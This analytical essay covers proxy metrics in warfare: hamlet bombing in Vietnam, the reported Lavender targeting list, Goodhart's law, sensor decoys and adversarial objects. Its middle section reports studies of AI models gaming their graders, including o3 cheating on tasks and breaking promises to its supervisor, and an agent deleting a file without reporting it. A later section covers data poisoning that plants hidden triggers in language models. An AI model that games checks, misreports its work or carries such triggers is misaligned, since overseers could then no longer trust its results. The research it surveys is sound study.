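The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Over the whole period, the share of months with strikes was only 4.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a threshold than in those just above. Hamlets were bombed in 26 percent of months on average, so Dell and Querubin had to scale up this difference about sixfold to estimate the effect of average bombing. This assumes that each additional month of strikes does roughly the same harm. The estimates are also imprecise. Given the standard error, the true effect for the guerrilla squads could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 49 points.

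The results apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a slightly lower grade. If the air force had good intelligence about a Viet Cong headquarters, it would have attacked regardless of the grade, and those attacks may have worked better. The study leaves out hamlets fully under Viet Cong control, about 3 percent of the monthly records, because they had no questionnaires.

The advisers supplied many of the outcomes as well as the scores, and they might have reported more guerrillas after a strike to justify it, or fewer to show that it had worked. Dell and Querubin therefore checked other records. Military files showed more American operations and attacks near the bombed hamlets in later months, which fits a decline in security. In surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets just below the thresholds reported more Viet Cong terrorism, although these samples were much smaller.

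A second comparison in the same study is suggestive but less conclusive. The Marine Corps, which commanded the northernmost military region, put more effort into local security and development than the army did in the region to the south. Among 302 hamlets near the boundary, those on the marines' side had better schooling and health care, and the Viet Cong attacked them less often. But the two services differed in other ways, and the difference in the overall security index was not statistically significant.

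Research on other wars has not always found that force backfires. Dell and Querubin cite a 2009 study by the political scientist Jason Lyall, who found that insurgent attacks fell in Chechen villages after Russian shelling. The effect of shelling may depend on whom it hits and on whether people have another side to join.

Even with these limits, the evidence is unusually strong for a wartime metric. Disputes over truck and body counts were mostly about whether the numbers were accurate. The hamlet scores could have been perfectly accurate and the bombing policy would still have failed, because a score measured how insecure a hamlet was, while planners needed to know what bombing would do to it. They could not have learned this by improving the questionnaire or the formula unless somebody had also compared what happened to similar hamlets with and without bombing. The government already had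 the records for that comparison on its computers during the war.

### Lavender

The Israeli system Lavender reportedly scored people instead of places. +972 Magazine and Local Call described it in April 2024, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Guardian published a similar account, but that account drew on the same sources, according to The Conversation, so it is not independent confirmation.

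The idea behind such a system was public before the war. A copy of the investigation at the AI Incident Database quotes a passage in which the commander of Unit 8200 argued for a machine that could produce thousands of potential targets in wartime. He wanted to remove a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

According to Fortune (2024), Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from photographs, phone data, patterns of communication and social media connections. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reports that a person with several suspicious features got a high score and became a potential target. At one point the list of potential targets reportedly had as many as 37,000 names.

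The training examples also included some civil defence workers. A model that learns to treat them as militants may give high scores to other people who do similar jobs and call the same colleagues. Such features also tend to occur together. Someone in a militant's chat group probably has his phone number and knows his friends, and the same may be true of the militant's brother. Depending on how the model combines these features, it could count one relationship as several separate reasons for suspicion, much as the hamlet formula could count the same fact twice.

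The officers said the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Some of the people it marked had only a loose connection to an armed group, or none, according to Longreads (2024), which published an extract from the investigation. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 would have been wrong. According to +972 Magazine, the figure came from a manual check of several hundred names early in the war, after which the army approved wide use of the list. A sample of that size is large enough to estimate an error rate fairly well. But the checkers compared the machine's choices with other intelligence, which could also have been mistaken, and the result applied only to the threshold in use at the time.

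The Israeli military rejected the central claim, saying that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military's position was that the data was only advisory and that people made the key decisions. The officers' account of how little checking those people did is a separate dispute. Nover observed in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender existed.

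Some evidence published soon afterwards fits the officers' account better than the denial. The Guardian reported on a recording of a 2023 conference at Tel Aviv University, where the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a tool that started with known members of a group and ranked other people by their resemblance to them. Staff then set a threshold. He said the unit used the tool in the 2021 fighting in Gaza, and that people still made the decisions. This supports the claim that the unit had such a system, but it doesn't confirm the 37,000 names, the error rate or the way officers used the scores after October 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, published later in 2024, says the organisation sent the military detailed questions in May and received no reply.

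### Lowering the threshold

One officer told +972 Magazine that the number of people on the list kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, he said, the machine brought up police and civil defence workers.

The next table shows why, using invented numbers. Suppose a system scores a million adults, of whom 30,000 belong to an armed group.

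| Score needed to enter the list | Members listed | Other people listed | Total | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 80 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 25% |
| 70 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 50% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 makes the list four times as long but produces twenty times as many errors. People just below a cutoff resemble known members less closely, and ordinary people far outnumber members. Even at a threshold of 70, the system lists only about 2 percent of the 970,000 people who don't belong to the group.

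The names added last are wrong much more often than the average suggests. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 raises the overall error rate to 25 percent, but 40 percent of the new names are wrong (4,000 of 10,000). At the next step, three-quarters of the new names are wrong. An officer deciding whether to lengthen the list needs the error rate for the additional names, which can't be found by checking the original 10,000.

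A high accuracy rate can hide these errors. At a threshold of 70, the system wrongly lists 20,000 people and misses 10,000 members. It still classifies 970,000 of the million adults correctly, so its accuracy is 97 percent even though half the people on its list are not members.

A high threshold is a problem for the army too, because at 90 the system misses 21,000 of the 30,000 members. Whoever sets the cutoff must therefore decide how many wrongly listed people to accept for each additional member found, and that decision cannot be derived from a formula alone. The thresholds in South Vietnam were at least fixed, so a hamlet needed the same score for an A in March as in June. If commanders can lower the threshold whenever they want more targets, the length of the list partly reflects how many targets they want.

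## What happens when a machine optimizes a proxy

The computers of the Vietnam War stored data and applied formulas that staff had set in advance. People did the optimizing, which took time. For instance, they moved soldiers and helicopters to whichever tactics produced higher body counts.

A trained AI model can learn to game a metric by itself. Training is a search in which a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, to improve a score. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely next time. If the score is a proxy, the search may find ways to raise it that the designers never considered. Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on its training signal or test without doing what its designers wanted. A lieutenant who invented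 bodies knew he was lying, but a model can learn equivalent behaviour simply because it scored well.

### Choosing the highest score

A proxy can mislead even when nobody cheats. Call a candidate's true value V, which nobody can see, and suppose its score is V plus an error, E. Assume that V and E are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero. The expected true value of a candidate with score p is then

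p × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

Here "var" means variance, a measure of how widely values spread. The best prediction of one normal variable from another is the known variable's value times the covariance of the two, divided by the known variable's variance. Because the errors are independent of the true values, the covariance of V and the score is var(V), and the variance of the score is the sum in the denominator.

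If true values and errors have equal variance, a score of 3 predicts a true value of 1.5. If the errors have four times the variance, the same score predicts only 0.6. Searching through more candidates raises the top scorer's expected true value, but also widens the expected gap between its score and its true value. With both variances at 1, the top scorer among 10 candidates has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. Among 1,000 candidates, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3.

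The ranking also goes wrong when some scores are noisier than others. A building with a score of 3 from the noisier data (predicted value 0.6) is a worse choice than one with a score of 2 from the better data (predicted value 1.0), but it ranks higher. Sorting by raw score therefore tends to move buildings with noisier data to the top of the list.

With normal errors, a higher score at least predicts a higher true value. This can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than a bell curve allows. For example, if both variances stay at 1 but a software fault adds ten points to one candidate in a thousand, a score of 4 still predicts a true value of about 2. A score of 10 almost certainly comes from the fault, and the candidate would have scored 0 without it, so the predicted true value is about 0. In a list of several thousand names, the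 faulty records would take most of the top places.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that when the errors in a score are heavy-tailed, a model can reach arbitrarily high scores without becoming any more useful, even with the usual penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. But the reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, so this is a risk for some scoring systems, not all of them.

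### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divided Goodhart's law into four forms. One is selection error, the exaggeration calculated above, which arises because choosing the highest score also selects for luck. It occurs even if nobody changes their behaviour, and a planner can correct for it if he knows how large the errors are.

Extreme cases are harder to correct because the relationship between the proxy and the goal may change outside the range where anyone checked it. A rise in the kill ratio from 5:1 to 10:1 may well reflect better fighting, but Speedy Express's ratio of 134:1 probably did not. Machine-learning models have a similar weakness. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that a model trained to spot flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

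The link between a sign of success and success itself breaks when someone acts on the sign instead of the cause. A hamlet chief who slept at home was a sign of security, so ordering every chief to sleep at home would have raised the hamlets' security scores without making the hamlets safer, and it might have got some of the chiefs killed. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a related problem in AI, where reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with what they believe will achieve it. For example, an AI system rewarded for each truck it destroyed would earn more by leaving the road open so that more trucks kept coming.

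A measure can be gamed only if someone or something responds to it. Officers responded to the body count, and an enemy can respond by planting false signals. In reward hacking, the gaming comes from the model being scored.

### Training against an imperfect judge

In 2022, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this kind of failure in language models. Developers often train these models using a reward model, a second AI trained on people's choices between answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. The researchers wanted to know what happens when a language model is optimized too far for a reward model's score. Asking people to check every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimized a language model's answers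 against the smaller ones.

The imitation's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score from the imitation, the large model's score fitted the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far the answers had moved from the language model's original behaviour. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the large model's score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. Making the imitation larger or training it on more data reduced the problem. Because the "true" judge was also a model, the experiment showed how one model's score diverged from another's, but it didn't measure how people would have rated the answers.

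Newer models can exploit the grader more directly. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 percent of its runs on a set of research-engineering tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to speed up a piece of code but instead found and returned the answer that the scoring program had already calculated.

A model that seeks only its grader's approval looks the same as one that tries to do good work, as long as the grader rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They further trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The second copy's documents reversed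 the two preferences. If the model's behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference in both cases, the model was seeking reward. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model might recognise a test.

Researchers applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could finish the work only by breaking that promise.

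| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke promises at a rate of about 87 percent, so the invented documents did not teach it to do so. The belief that its grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour. Across 14 coding tests of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also tended to follow the grader's preference more as training went on. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

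This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but it may not do so in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. That study was a course project, and Olmo 3 had probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3. The o3 versions were unfinished models that OpenAI had not prepared for release.

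### Why varied training can favour reward-seeking

Adding more kinds of training task may discourage tricks that work on only one task but favour more general ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

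Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they are all on one task, a trick specific to that task has up to 10,000 chances to earn reward. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each task-specific trick has only 100 chances, while the habit of working out what the grader checks still has 10,000.

Doing what the user wants is as general a strategy as reward-seeking, so varied training should favour both. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where the grader makes mistakes, because a model that has learned how the grader scores can collect reward there that an honest model can't. *Physics of RL* finds, in a toy model, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. A toy model can show that the mechanism is coherent, but not how strong it is in a commercial training run.

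*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate flaws. In one, models could raise a proxy metric without achieving the goal. Models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published test results for 20 models working as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

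In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Faisal reports a rate of 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Modern training therefore does not inevitably produce cheating, and the choice of model makes a very large difference.

The rates are averages over the 25 scenarios, so they may not show where the cheating happens. A model would score 8 percent if it always cheated in two scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated 8 percent of the time in every scenario. For an organisation whose work resembles one of those two scenarios, the first model would be useless, while the second would only be unreliable.

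Undetected cheating also inflates measures of ability. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. The pass rate overstated their real success by more than half, and for some models by as much as five times. A buyer who compared only pass rates could choose a worse model because it cheated more.

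Agents that share their work can learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Among those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected, 34 percent did. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. So a reviewer who catches a bad submission but leaves it in a shared record may still help the cheat spread.

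### Proxies in military software

These experiments were run on computers, mostly with coding tasks and tests, and none shows that a military system in use cheats to get its targets approved. Most AI that armed forces are known to use is either a classifier, which sorts data into categories, or a language-model assistant. Neither is normally rewarded for battlefield results. A classifier that labels a vehicle doesn't try to influence the officer who checks the label.

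This could change. Probasco and colleagues report that NATO's research organisation set up a team to study how reinforcement learning could support military decisions. Language models also have habits from the training that companies gave them. If software requires two sources for each target nomination, an agent that has learned to satisfy automatic checks might enter the same intelligence report twice under different names. This is an inference from how such agents behave on other tasks, but developers could test for it before giving the software to a headquarters.

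A classifier can optimize a proxy if its labels measure the wrong thing. Officers' approvals would be easy to collect in large numbers as training data for software that ranks targets. But a model trained on them would learn what officers approve, which may differ from what is correct. For example, a site might have a 90 percent chance of being a missile launcher, but officers approve only half of such sites because the images are blurred. Another site has a 70 percent chance, but officers approve 80 percent of sites like it because the images are sharp. Ranking by predicted approval would put the second site first, even though it is less likely to be a launcher. The approval rate would then rise, and managers might take this as proof that the software had improved.

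A plan's score in a simulation is another proxy. Probasco and colleagues list generating plans and forecasting their chances of success among the proposed uses of military AI. They also cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. Software that generates 1,000 plans and keeps the one with the highest simulated score will tend to pick a plan that benefits from the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator underestimates how often trucks break down, for instance, the winning plan may depend on a long supply route.

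AI can also run the simulation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict how computer environments respond to an agent's actions. Its reward was the average of five scores, which improved unevenly. Over 440 training steps, consistency rose by 0.29 points and quality by 0.11. Formatting improved early, while consistency took about 250 steps to make most of its gains. Factual accuracy was the lowest score throughout. A commander who saw only the average improving might not notice that the simulator was still weakest on facts.

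Some of the most widely quoted measures of military AI are its speed and number of users. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the success of Maven largely in these terms, citing 20 staff doing the work of 2,000 and 20,000 active users by 2025. It argues that similar software could shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions while maintaining quality and human judgement. Speed helps when a target is about to move. But developers can increase it immediately by removing a slow check, while the extra errors are noticed only if somebody looks for them. In that case, people would be optimizing the proxy, as they did in Vietnam.

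### When strikes supply the labels

Strike records are attractive as training data because they come from the war being fought, but they can also teach a model its own mistakes. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a covered lorry is a missile launcher. Twenty percent of such lorries are launchers, and the model's original training data, which analysts checked carefully, gives the right figure. Officers normally approve strikes only when the estimate is above 50 percent, but early in the war, under pressure for targets, they strike 100 of these lorries anyway.

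Suppose a military strikes 100 covered lorries as suspected launchers. Twenty are launchers and 80 are ordinary lorries. Analysts identify 40 of the mistakes from other intelligence. The other 40 lorries are too badly burnt to identify, so staff leave them in the records as launchers, the reason they were struck. The records now show 60 launchers among the 100 lorries. If developers train the next model on these records, it will estimate that 60 percent of covered lorries are launchers, and officers will start to approve strikes on them routinely.

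| Round of strikes | Model's estimate beforehand | Lorries struck | Actual launchers | Mistakes recognised | Recorded as launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100 | 20 | 40 | 60 (60%) |
| 2 | 60% | 500 | 100 | 200 | 300 (60%) |
| 3 | 60% | 500 | 100 | 100 | 400 (80%) |

In the second round, the model seems perfectly accurate because its prediction of 60 percent matches the records, although four out of five lorries were ordinary. Before the third round, the armed force starts using the model to help assess the damage. The model also tends to identify wrecked lorries as launchers, so analysts recognise only a quarter of the mistakes, and the next model's estimate rises to 80 percent. By then aircraft have struck 880 ordinary lorries.

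The result depends on how many mistakes the analysts catch. If t is the true share of launchers and c is the share of mistakes that analysts catch, the recorded share is t + (1 − t)(1 − c). If analysts had caught 90 percent of the mistakes in the first round, the recorded share would have been 28 percent, too low for routine approval. Developers could also keep the original, carefully checked examples in the training data, or leave out every strike whose result nobody had independently confirmed.

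No public evidence shows that Maven or an Israeli system learns from its own strikes in this way. The closest tested case comes from policing. In 2016 Lum and Isaac ran a crime-prediction algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have sent officers mainly to neighbourhoods where police had already recorded many drug crimes, even though survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread across the city. More patrols there would have produced more crime records, which would have led the algorithm to predict even more crime in the same neighbourhoods.

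Strike records have the same gap as those police records, because they contain no results from places where nobody acted. If a new launcher looks like a bus and the model gives it a low score, no aircraft attacks it, so the model gets no label that would correct the error.

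## How an enemy exploits what is measured

Thunder and frogs set off sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail at random, but an enemy who knows what a sensor responds to can set it off when and where he chooses, or move supplies in ways it does not register. There is much better evidence that the North Vietnamese avoided the sensors than that they fooled them, although popular accounts of the war dwell on their tricks for fooling them.

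### Stories of fooled sensors

The North Vietnamese knew about the sensors. According to Nalty, Major General Dinh Duc Thieu believed that his side could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run, because a plane planting sensors came in less steeply and its load appeared to take longer to reach the ground. Soldiers who had seen roughly where the load landed could search for it.

The evidence is strongest for the removal of sensors, because some sensors transmitted the sound of their own removal. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a tape, played to a Senate committee, of men chopping down a tree to get a sensor out of its branches, then screaming as the tree falls on them. On another occasion, a North Vietnamese sergeant told a soldier to climb a tree and fetch a sensor's parachute because he wanted the cloth for his girlfriend's dress. Rosenau writes that soldiers also appear to have shot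 sensors out of trees and removed their batteries. These accounts do not show how many sensors the Americans lost this way.

The evidence for recorded truck noise is weaker. Nalty raises it only as a possibility, writing that soldiers might deceive a sensor "perhaps by simply playing a recording of truck noises". Rosenau also mentions tapes, but relies on two earlier books rather than military records. A loudspeaker could fool a microphone, but it would not shake the ground as a truck does. To imitate a convoy, the noise would also have to reach several sensors in the right order.

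Air & Space Forces Magazine also reports that soldiers herded animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine from branches, but gives no source for either story. Urine could have fooled only the chemical sensors, which were a minority. Animals could set off a seismic sensor, but cattle walking at 4 km/h would take nearly four times as long to get from one sensor to the next as a truck at 15 km/h, so an analyst had a way to tell them apart.

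The Ho Chi Minh Trail, a travel website, repeats claims, which it calls unverified, that the North Vietnamese moved sensors or drove trucks in circles around them. It quotes a former target analyst at Nakhon Phanom who doubts this. He argues that crews would have seen trucks circling by day, and that at night the roads were too narrow and cratered for it. He says analysts would have noticed from their printouts that a sensor was missing, and that when one sensor in a string became very active, they attributed the activity to a fault.

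His points about the roads are persuasive, but an analyst would have mistaken a successful deception for a real convoy, which makes him a poor witness to it. The 1969 study cited by Caine is better evidence, because its sensor counts closely matched what airmen saw. If fake convoys had been common, the sensors should have counted many more trucks than the airmen did, but analysts only slightly overcounted large convoys. Such deception was therefore probably rare until late 1969, though we cannot tell from the study what happened afterwards.

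### Avoiding the sensors and the aircraft

The North Vietnamese had less need to fool the sensors because they had many ways around them. They kept building roads where no sensors lay, and they hid the roads they had. The 559th Transportation Group, the army unit that ran the trail, wove treetops together over the road and replanted greenery its work had disturbed. According to Rosenau, North Vietnam later said the group had camouflaged nearly 2,000 miles of the trail. By January 1973, Nalty writes, trucks could drive its whole length under cover, coming into the open only to cross streams. They forded some streams and crossed others on bridges built just below the water's surface. The canopy hid trucks from the crews sent to find them, although sensors could still detect the ground shaking.

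Convoys also ran in the gap between the day and night patrols, especially in the last dry-season campaign. American fighter-bombers returned to base late in the afternoon, when their ground crews changed shifts. The gunships waited for darkness, because twilight blinded the gunships' infrared sensors and anti-aircraft gunners could see the aircraft against a pale sky. For a few hours the trucks could move in relative safety, even if every sensor on the road was working, and a daily total of sorties would not have shown the gap.

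The bombing was predictable in other ways too. Colonel William Skliar, who ran the Seventh Air Force's control centre during the 1970–71 campaign, complained that aircraft attacked much the same stretches of road every dry season. The North Vietnamese could therefore put their repair crews and guns there in advance.

Air & Space Forces Magazine describes how supplies travelled south in small loads on trucks, bicycles and porters' backs. In the wet season, much of the cargo floated. North Vietnamese engineers built dikes and jetties to keep the water deep in the Banghiang and Kong rivers, then released sealed drums and watertight bags into the current. Men posted about every half mile cleared jams. The drifting cargo made no noise and did not shake the ground, so it did not set off the sensors. In the summer of 1970, aircrews reported destroying 54 of the 140 structures on one stretch of the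 Banghiang, but the North Vietnamese had repaired them all by November.

Deception is also well attested on the rivers. American aircraft dropped mines that exploded when metal disturbed their magnetic fuses. The North Vietnamese wrapped chains around logs and floated them ahead of the cargo, and Nalty says the chains rarely failed to set off the mines.

Fuel moved through plastic pipes about four inches across. The first pipeline entered Laos early in 1969, and there were six by the end of 1970. A single air strike could not cut a line for more than 18 hours. Colonel Charles Morrison, who headed the fighter division at Seventh Air Force headquarters, tried to explain that the enemy could switch between roads, rivers and porters, but found this "a hard thing to get across to people, they are so truck oriented".

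Rough arithmetic supports his complaint. American analysts put normal traffic on the Banghiang at 40 tons a day, almost as much as the 43 tons they thought communist forces in South Vietnam needed from the entire trail. The river carried cargo for only part of the year, and not all of it went to South Vietnam, but there were no trucks to count on this route.

They could manage on so little because Hanoi largely controlled when they fought. Colonel Herman Gilster, a wartime air force analyst, later argued that North Vietnam could make effective use of whatever reached the South, at least until the 1972 offensive committed it to continuous fighting. For example, if 40 tons arrive each day and the army uses 20 while it avoids battle, it saves 1,600 tons in 80 days. It can then sustain an attack that uses 200 tons a day for ten days, drawing 160 tons a day from its savings and the rest from new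 deliveries. Bombing that halved deliveries to 20 tons a day would stop it from saving anything, but bombing that cut them by a quarter would only double the time it needed to save the 1,600 tons.

### When a signal triggers a strike

Deception does more damage when people act on a signal than when they only record it. Suppose a detector responds to 90% of trucks and 10% of harmless objects, such as farm carts. With 100 of each on the road, it gives 100 signals, and 90 of them are right. If the enemy then puts out 900 decoys and half of them set off the detector, it gives 550 signals, and only 90 of them come from trucks.

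| Object | Number on the road | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless objects | 100 | 10 |
| Decoys | 900 | 450 |
| Total | 1,100 | 550 |

Only 90 of the 550 signals now come from trucks, so signals are correct about 16 percent of the time instead of 90 percent. The detector recognises trucks and farm carts as well as before. If its developers repeat their original test, which included no decoys, they will get the same good result.

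If commanders only want to know how busy the road is, they can correct for this once they learn of the decoys, but they cannot take back a strike. Suppose they have enough aircraft for 100 strikes a night and every bomb hits what the crew aims at. Before the decoys, the crews hit 90 trucks. Afterwards, if they choose among the signals at random, they hit about 16. If each decoy they hit burns and they report it as a truck, the reported total is about the same on both nights.

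Rosenau writes that the North Vietnamese scattered petrol-soaked rags along the trail so that pilots would think they had hit real targets. A burning rag could supply the fire that crews needed to claim a truck under the stricter counting rule of 1971. Rosenau takes this from a later book on air force special operations, so it is not much better established than the story about recordings of trucks.

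A decoy can help both the enemy who builds it and the officer who reports destroying it. If superiors judge the officer by the number of targets destroyed, exposing decoys makes his results look worse. The enemy can also learn about the detector from each strike by seeing which decoys attract bombs, and then build more of those.

### Decoys in Kosovo, Ukraine and Iran

During NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, Serbian forces in Kosovo made false guns from logs and old truck wheels. They also stretched plastic sheeting across a river to look like a bridge. When the campaign ended, American officials said aircraft had destroyed about 120 tanks. A NATO review that September put the number of tanks successfully struck at 93. In May 2000, *Newsweek* reported that air force investigators who searched Kosovo had found only 14 destroyed tanks.

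Decoys cannot explain that whole difference. Some bombs missed, and some tanks may have been counted twice. The ground search was better evidence than a pilot's report, but it could miss wrecks that the Serbs had already removed, as NATO argued they had.

In August 2022 *The Washington Post* reported that Ukraine was using wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. Ukrainian officials said the copies had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles in a few weeks. An American diplomat said Russia claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. The Ukrainian figure comes from the side that built the decoys, but the Russian claim was impossible, like some of the truck counts in Laos.

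Russia has used decoys on a larger scale. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that more than half of the drones flying at Ukraine were unarmed. Decoys use up the defenders' ammunition and make the interception rate harder to interpret. Suppose Russia sends 50 armed drones and 50 decoys, and the defenders stop 90 of the 100. If the ten that get through are all armed, the defenders have stopped only 80 percent of the armed drones.

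The evidence from the 2026 war with Iran is less clear. *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, claims that American strike footage shows attacks on empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys. This is one side's account of its enemy's failures. Even if it is right about the footage, a selection of videos cannot show what share of strikes hit worthless targets.

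The United States has been using decoys against Iran as well. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying On* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes wreckage that is the clearest evidence yet of American ADM-160s over the country. An ADM-160 is a small flying decoy that imitates an aircraft on radar. Air defence crews give away their positions if they switch on their radars to track it, but if they ignore it, they may be ignoring a real aircraft.

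### Altered objects

A wooden rocket launcher can fool a person as well as a computer, but researchers have also built objects that fool image-recognition models and would not fool most people. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, which still looked like a stop sign to a human driver. In video taken from a moving car, the model misclassified it as a speed-limit sign in about 85 percent of frames. That same year, Anish Athalye and colleagues made a plastic turtle with a pattern on its shell designed to fool a model, which classified it as a rifle in 82 percent of photographs and as a turtle in only 2 percent.

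Both teams could study the model while designing the object, which an enemy usually could not do with a military system. But some methods require much less knowledge. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, of a system trained to detect people. Eight marines had to approach it undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system had learned to recognise marines walking, but nobody had trained it to flag a moving box.

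Something similar may have happened in the war in Ukraine. Russia laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, which a person would still recognise as aircraft. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the tyres made it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise the bombers as planes. Moore gave no error rate.

Such mistakes can also spread further than a human error. If one analyst mistakes a decoy for a launcher, a colleague may still recognize it, but a pattern that an enemy finds to fool a model will probably fool every copy of that model, at every headquarters that uses it.

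### Corrupted data

An enemy can also tamper with the examples a model learns from, which researchers call data poisoning. In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues trained a model to read traffic signs. The training pictures included some stop signs with a small sticker and a false label. The model read ordinary signs well but mistook more than 90 percent of stop signs with the sticker for speed-limit signs. A normal accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because its pictures would not have included the sticker.

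Language models have the same weakness. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models did not need more poisoned documents, even though they had trained on far more text, so a huge training set does not by itself protect a model. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the experiment does not show that an enemy could as easily make a model recommend the wrong target.

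Armed forces can keep their training data secret, but the enemy still influences what goes into it. Every decoy that staff record as a real launcher can become a false label used to train the next model, and the enemy does not have to break into a computer to put it there.

An enemy can also feed false information to a model that was trained on good data. Ships broadcast their positions by radio, and these signals can be faked. One night in June 2021, public tracking data showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate sailing to within about two miles of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol, but live webcams showed both ships still moored in the Ukrainian port of Odesa.

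### Checking one sensor against another

The usual reply to worries about deception, which the webcams illustrate, is that several kinds of sensor are much harder to fool than one. Some evidence from Vietnam supports this. Rosenau reports that pairing a small seismic sensor with a magnetic one reduced false alarms. A magnetic sensor responds to metal, so neither cattle nor a tape of truck noises would set it off. Nalty describes analysts who, when a detector picked up petrol engines, turned on a nearby microphone and listened for the sounds of a repair shop or supply dump. This helped them find where trucks parked or transferred their cargo.

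Adding a second type of sensor can make detections much more reliable. Suppose commanders add a heat sensor to the detector in the example above and strike only when both respond. The heat sensor picks up 90 percent of trucks and 10 percent of harmless objects, but only 5 percent of decoys, because most of them are cold. If the two sensors' errors are independent, both will respond to 81 trucks, one harmless object and about 23 decoys. About 78 percent of these joint detections are trucks, compared with 16 percent of detections by the original detector alone.

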